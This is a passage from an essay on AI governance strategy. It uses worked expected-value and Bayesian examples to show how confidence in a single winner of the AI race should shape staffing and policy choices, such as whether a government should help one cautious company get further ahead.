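If confidence rises from 60% to 99%, the first team grows by about two-thirds and the second shrinks from forty people to one. That one person would have to work on treaties, inspections and defences for countries without leading AI companies. In practice the split would be less stark, because some work, such as protecting models from theft and making AIs do what their developers intend, is valuable however many projects there are.

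Near-certainty could also justify measures that would be reckless at 60% confidence. Suppose a government considers helping one cautious company get further ahead. If there will be a single winner anyway, the policy does 10 units of good by making the cautious company the winner. If there won't be, it does 40 units of harm by provoking a race or creating a dominant power that would not otherwise have existed. At 60% confidence in a single winner, the policy does 10 units of harm on average, and at 99% it does 9.5 units of good. The government should be more than 80% confident before trying it, and should take into account that the policy itself makes a single winner more likely.

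A person's credence also affects how they respond to new evidence. Suppose researchers found that followers were keeping up even as AI research accelerated, a result five times as likely if there will be no single winner as if there will be one. Someone at 60% should drop to 23% and move 37 of the foundation's 100 people to the other team. Someone at 99% should drop only to 95% and move four.
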